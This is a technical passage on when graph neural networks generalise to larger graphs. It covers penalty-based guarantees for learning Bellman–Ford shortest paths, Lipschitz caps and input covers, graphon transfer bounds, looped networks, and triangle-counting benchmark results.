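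Eight training graphs, each with one or two edges, determine this network's behaviour. Four test how it treats an edge length, and the other four test how it passes on a distance that a node already has. Even without a penalty, if the error at every node of these graphs is below ε/20, then the error on a graph of any size is at most ε times the correct distance, plus ε.

Wider networks with more layers have enough freedom to fit a few small graphs in other ways, so the main theorem adds a penalty. The loss is the average absolute error plus η times the number of non-zero parameters. Let K be the number of Bellman–Ford steps, L the number of network layers, and m the number of layers in each of the small networks inside them. The proof then has four steps:

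1. A network can carry out the algorithm with mL + mK + K non-zero parameters. With K = L = m = 2, this is 10, although a network with 64 hidden units has more than a thousand parameters in total.
2. No network with fewer non-zero parameters is accurate on all the training graphs.
3. A network with no spare parameters reduces to K simple updates. Each one takes a minimum over neighbours of the distance plus a multiple of the edge length, then rescales the result.
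4. Training paths with different edge lengths force these multiples to be almost exactly right.

The penalty must also be weak enough that reducing it never justifies giving up accuracy. The theorem requires that removing all of these parameters would reduce the penalty by less than half the loss from an error of 1 at a single training node. If this holds and the loss is within ε of its minimum, every computed distance on every graph is correct to within a factor of 1 ± Mε, where M is the number of training nodes that count towards the loss.

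The theorem depends on the training graphs as much as on the penalty. If every training graph had only one edge, a two-layer network could carry out one step in its first layer and copy the result in its second. That takes 7 non-zero parameters instead of 10, so the same penalty would favour a network that fails on paths with two edges. As in the grokking experiments with sparsity penalties, the penalty helps when the correct rule has the lowest penalty of those that fit the training data.

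Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of non-zero parameters, so Nerem and colleagues used an L1 penalty in their experiments instead. On a test set that included complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, the relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. The next table gives results on larger, sparse random graphs. For the six-step results, they applied the trained two-step network three times.

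| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, L1 | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.088 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.004 |

Even without the penalty, the error after two steps does not grow with the size of these graphs. A network built around a minimum already suits the task, and the average degree was 5 at every size. The penalty makes each step more accurate, which matters most when the network repeats its steps.

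### Capping the rate of change

A more general theorem in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* replaces the parameter count with a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of distance between two inputs. Computing this constant exactly is difficult, but the weights give an upper limit B. For an ordinary ReLU network, B can be the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices. The ReLU weights (8, 2) and (4, 4) from an earlier example both give B = 16, although their L2 norms differ.

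Let B\* be a limit on the target's rate of change. The penalty is

η × max(0, B − B\*).

It is zero as long as B does not exceed B\*. The training set must cover the input space, so that every possible input lies within a small distance r of some training input. We can then bound the error on a new input x by comparing it with the nearest training input:

- Between the two inputs, the network's output changes by at most B × r.
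- Between the same inputs, the correct output changes by at most B\* × r.
- At the training input, the network is wrong by at most its training error there.

The error at x is at most the sum of these three. A small penalty keeps B close to B\* or below it, so a fine enough cover and a small enough training loss make the error as small as required for every input at once. This guarantee bounds the worst-case error, whereas earlier guarantees for norm penalties bounded the average error over the training distribution.

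An L2 penalty pushes every nonzero weight toward zero, however small the weight is. Suppose the correct rule is y = 2x, the model is y = wx, and the only training input is x = 1. With half the squared error as the loss and an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, the best weight is 1.82, so every output is 9% too small. With a cap at B\* = 2 instead, the best weight is exactly 2.

The cap alone does not identify the correct rule, as the two-weight example shows. The model fits the input (1, 2) with output 1, and its rate of change is the L2 norm of its weights. If the correct rule has weights (1, 0), then B\* = 1. Every interpolating solution on the line segment from (1, 0) to (−0.6, 0.8) satisfies the cap, and the outputs of these solutions on the new input (1, 0) range from 1 to −0.6. A vanishing L2 penalty would select the midpoint of that segment, (0.2, 0.4).

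The rest of the guarantee depends on the training data. The new input (1, 0) is 2 away from the training input, so the three-part bound allows an error of up to (1 + 1) × 2 = 4. Adding a training example at (1, 0.1), with its correct output of 1, reduces the bound to 0.2.

Covering the input space can take a very large number of examples. For a single input between 0 and 1, with B\* = 2 and a permitted error of 0.1, the theorem requires 90 evenly spaced examples. With ten such inputs and the same spacing for each, the number is 90¹⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁹.

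### How a finite set can cover graphs of every size

Finitely many training graphs can come close to all larger ones when the network averages over neighbours or takes their minimum or maximum, provided that node values and edge lengths stay within fixed limits. For example, averaging gives the same result for a node with 1,000 neighbours, 300 of which have the value 1 and the rest 0, as for a node with 10 neighbours, 3 of which have the value 1 and the rest 0. For a fixed number of layers, a finite set of surroundings can then approximate all others to any given accuracy.

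Sums lack this property. Every node in a complete graph with n nodes has degree n − 1, so nodes from complete graphs of different sizes differ in degree by at least 1. If the degree changes by at most B\* per unit of distance, these nodes must be at least 1/B\* apart, and no finite set has a member close to every one of them. The guarantee therefore does not cover edge counting on graphs of unlimited degree. The three-parameter network could still learn to count edges from two graphs, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

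*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* also shows that the theorem covers Bellman–Ford with a fixed number of steps. It extends this result to problems that can be rewritten as shortest-path problems, such as choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a knapsack, when the number of items is limited.

To apply the theorem, someone has to choose B\*, and the networks must be able to approximate the target while B stays at or below B\*. This can fail even when the target changes slowly, because B may greatly overstate a network's true rate of change. If B\* is too low, the penalty pushes training away from the correct rule, while a value that is too high requires a finer cover and so more examples. In the one-input example, raising B\* from 2 to 5 doubles the number of examples from 90 to 180. The general theorem gives no method for constructing the training set, and it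 does not show that gradient descent reaches a low enough loss.

In *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider dense graphs, each generated from a graphon, a rule that sets how strongly each pair of node types connects. For a network with a limited rate of change, they bound the difference between its outputs on two graphs by a constant times the sum of the two graphs' sampling errors and the mismatch between their graphons. A larger training graph can reduce its own sampling error, but not the mismatch.

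The sampling errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many nodes halve them, but the mismatch from training on graphs from the wrong source stays the same however large the graphs are. The bound also limits only how much the outputs differ, not how accurate they are. The outputs of a network that returns zero for every graph never differ, even when zero is wrong, so a low rate of change is useful only if the correct outputs are also similar.

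### A weighted L1 penalty and its tests

For shortest paths, *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* replaces the general cover with K + 1 training graphs, each a path of K edges. In K of these graphs, a different edge has a large length x and all other edges have length zero. In the last graph, every edge has length zero and the source starts at x. The correct distance at the end of every path is x. When K = 2, the three paths separately test whether the network passes on the starting value, the first edge length and the second edge length unchanged.

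The penalty is an L1 norm in which the weights of later layers count more. A weight in a late layer affects the starting value and all earlier edge lengths, so the penalty counts it once for each of them. The proof shows that fitting the paths pushes the factor on each edge length towards 1, while the penalty pushes biases and negative weights towards zero. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, for ε up to 1/2, the error on any graph is at most ε times the correct distance, plus ε.

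This penalty works with gradient descent, unlike a count of non-zero parameters. But for two steps and two-layer subnetworks, the theorem requires η to be about 2 billion and x about 90 billion. The experiments used η = 0.1 and x = 50, with some extra training graphs. They also used a wider first aggregation step than the theorem allows, so the theorem does not directly explain their success. The paper shows that networks without biases do not need exponentially large constants, and conjectures that an ordinary L1 penalty is enough.

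The tests compared three penalties of the same strength on random, complete, star-shaped and path-like graphs. The table gives the average relative error and its standard deviation over three seeds.

| Penalty | 64 nodes | 256 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted L1 | 0.003 ± 0.000 | 0.003 ± 0.000 | 0.003 ± 0.000 |
| Ordinary L1 | 0.006 ± 0.001 | 0.005 ± 0.001 | 0.006 ± 0.001 |
| L2 | 0.034 ± 0.050 | 0.034 ± 0.051 | 0.037 ± 0.056 |

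None of the errors clearly grew with graph size, so all three penalties led to networks that generalise from a few short paths to graphs with 1,024 nodes. The weighted penalty had about half the error of ordinary L1. The average for L2 was about ten times as high, but its standard deviation was larger than its mean, so one of the three runs was probably much worse than the others. This is evidence that L2 is less reliable here, but not that it generally selects a network that fails on larger graphs.

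Two other tests show limits that a penalty cannot remove. When the source node was not marked, a standard network had an error of 0.84 on graphs with 64 nodes, because its input did not show which node to measure distances from. When a two-layer network was used to predict the result of three Bellman–Ford steps, its error was 1.54, because information travels only one edge per layer.

### Tasks that need more steps on larger graphs

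The limit on depth matters for size generalisation because shortest routes in larger graphs can have more edges. Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, study tasks where the region that determines the correct output grows with the graph. They prove that on these tasks a network of fixed depth lacks the information needed to compute the correct output, whatever its weights.

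In one of their examples, each node on a ring has an independent random value with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct output adds up all values within distance R and divides by √(2R + 1). A network with d layers can use only 2d + 1 of the 2R + 1 values, so for d below R, its mean squared error is at least

1 − (2d + 1)/(2R + 1).

A two-layer network can be exact for R = 2, but for R = 10 its error is at least 0.76. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

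Repeating the same trained layers lets the network reach farther across a graph without new weights. But small errors in each update can compound, so a good result at the training depth does not ensure accuracy when the layers are repeated. If each application makes all distances 1% too long, the error is about 2% after two applications and 170% after 100. In the shortest-path experiments by Nerem and colleagues, repeating the unpenalised network three times raised its error three- to fivefold, while the L1-penalised network stayed accurate.

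Wang and colleagues also propose a correction for inaccurate updates. They keep the trained layers fixed and train a small additional network to adjust the values between repetitions. This again requires labelled graphs larger than the original training graphs, here of intermediate size.

### Counting triangles

The positive guarantees depend on a close match between the network, the task and the training graphs. Standard networks did worse in recent tests on a less well-matched task. *GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025) trained nine architectures on synthetic graphs with 50 to 200 nodes and tested the best versions on graphs with up to 700. The tasks were to identify each node's community and to count the triangles in the whole graph. The nodes carried random features, so the networks could tell them apart in ways that are impossible when all nodes start with the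 same value.

Accuracy on community detection fell by only about 2% on larger graphs. A node's neighbours provide most of the information for this task, and their number need not change with the size of the graph. Triangle counting was harder, and only three architectures solved it even at the training sizes. One of them, the graph isomorphism network (GIN), a standard graph network that adds up the values of each node's neighbours, failed on the larger graphs.

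The other two, GPS and neural sheaf diffusion, remained accurate, although neural sheaf diffusion ran out of memory on the largest graphs. GPS combines ordinary message passing with attention over the whole graph, and neural sheaf diffusion learns how to transform values as they pass along each edge. Van Langendonck and colleagues suggest that standard graph networks overfit to the sizes of their training graphs. They compared architectures, not penalties, so their tests don't show whether a different penalty would have helped GIN.
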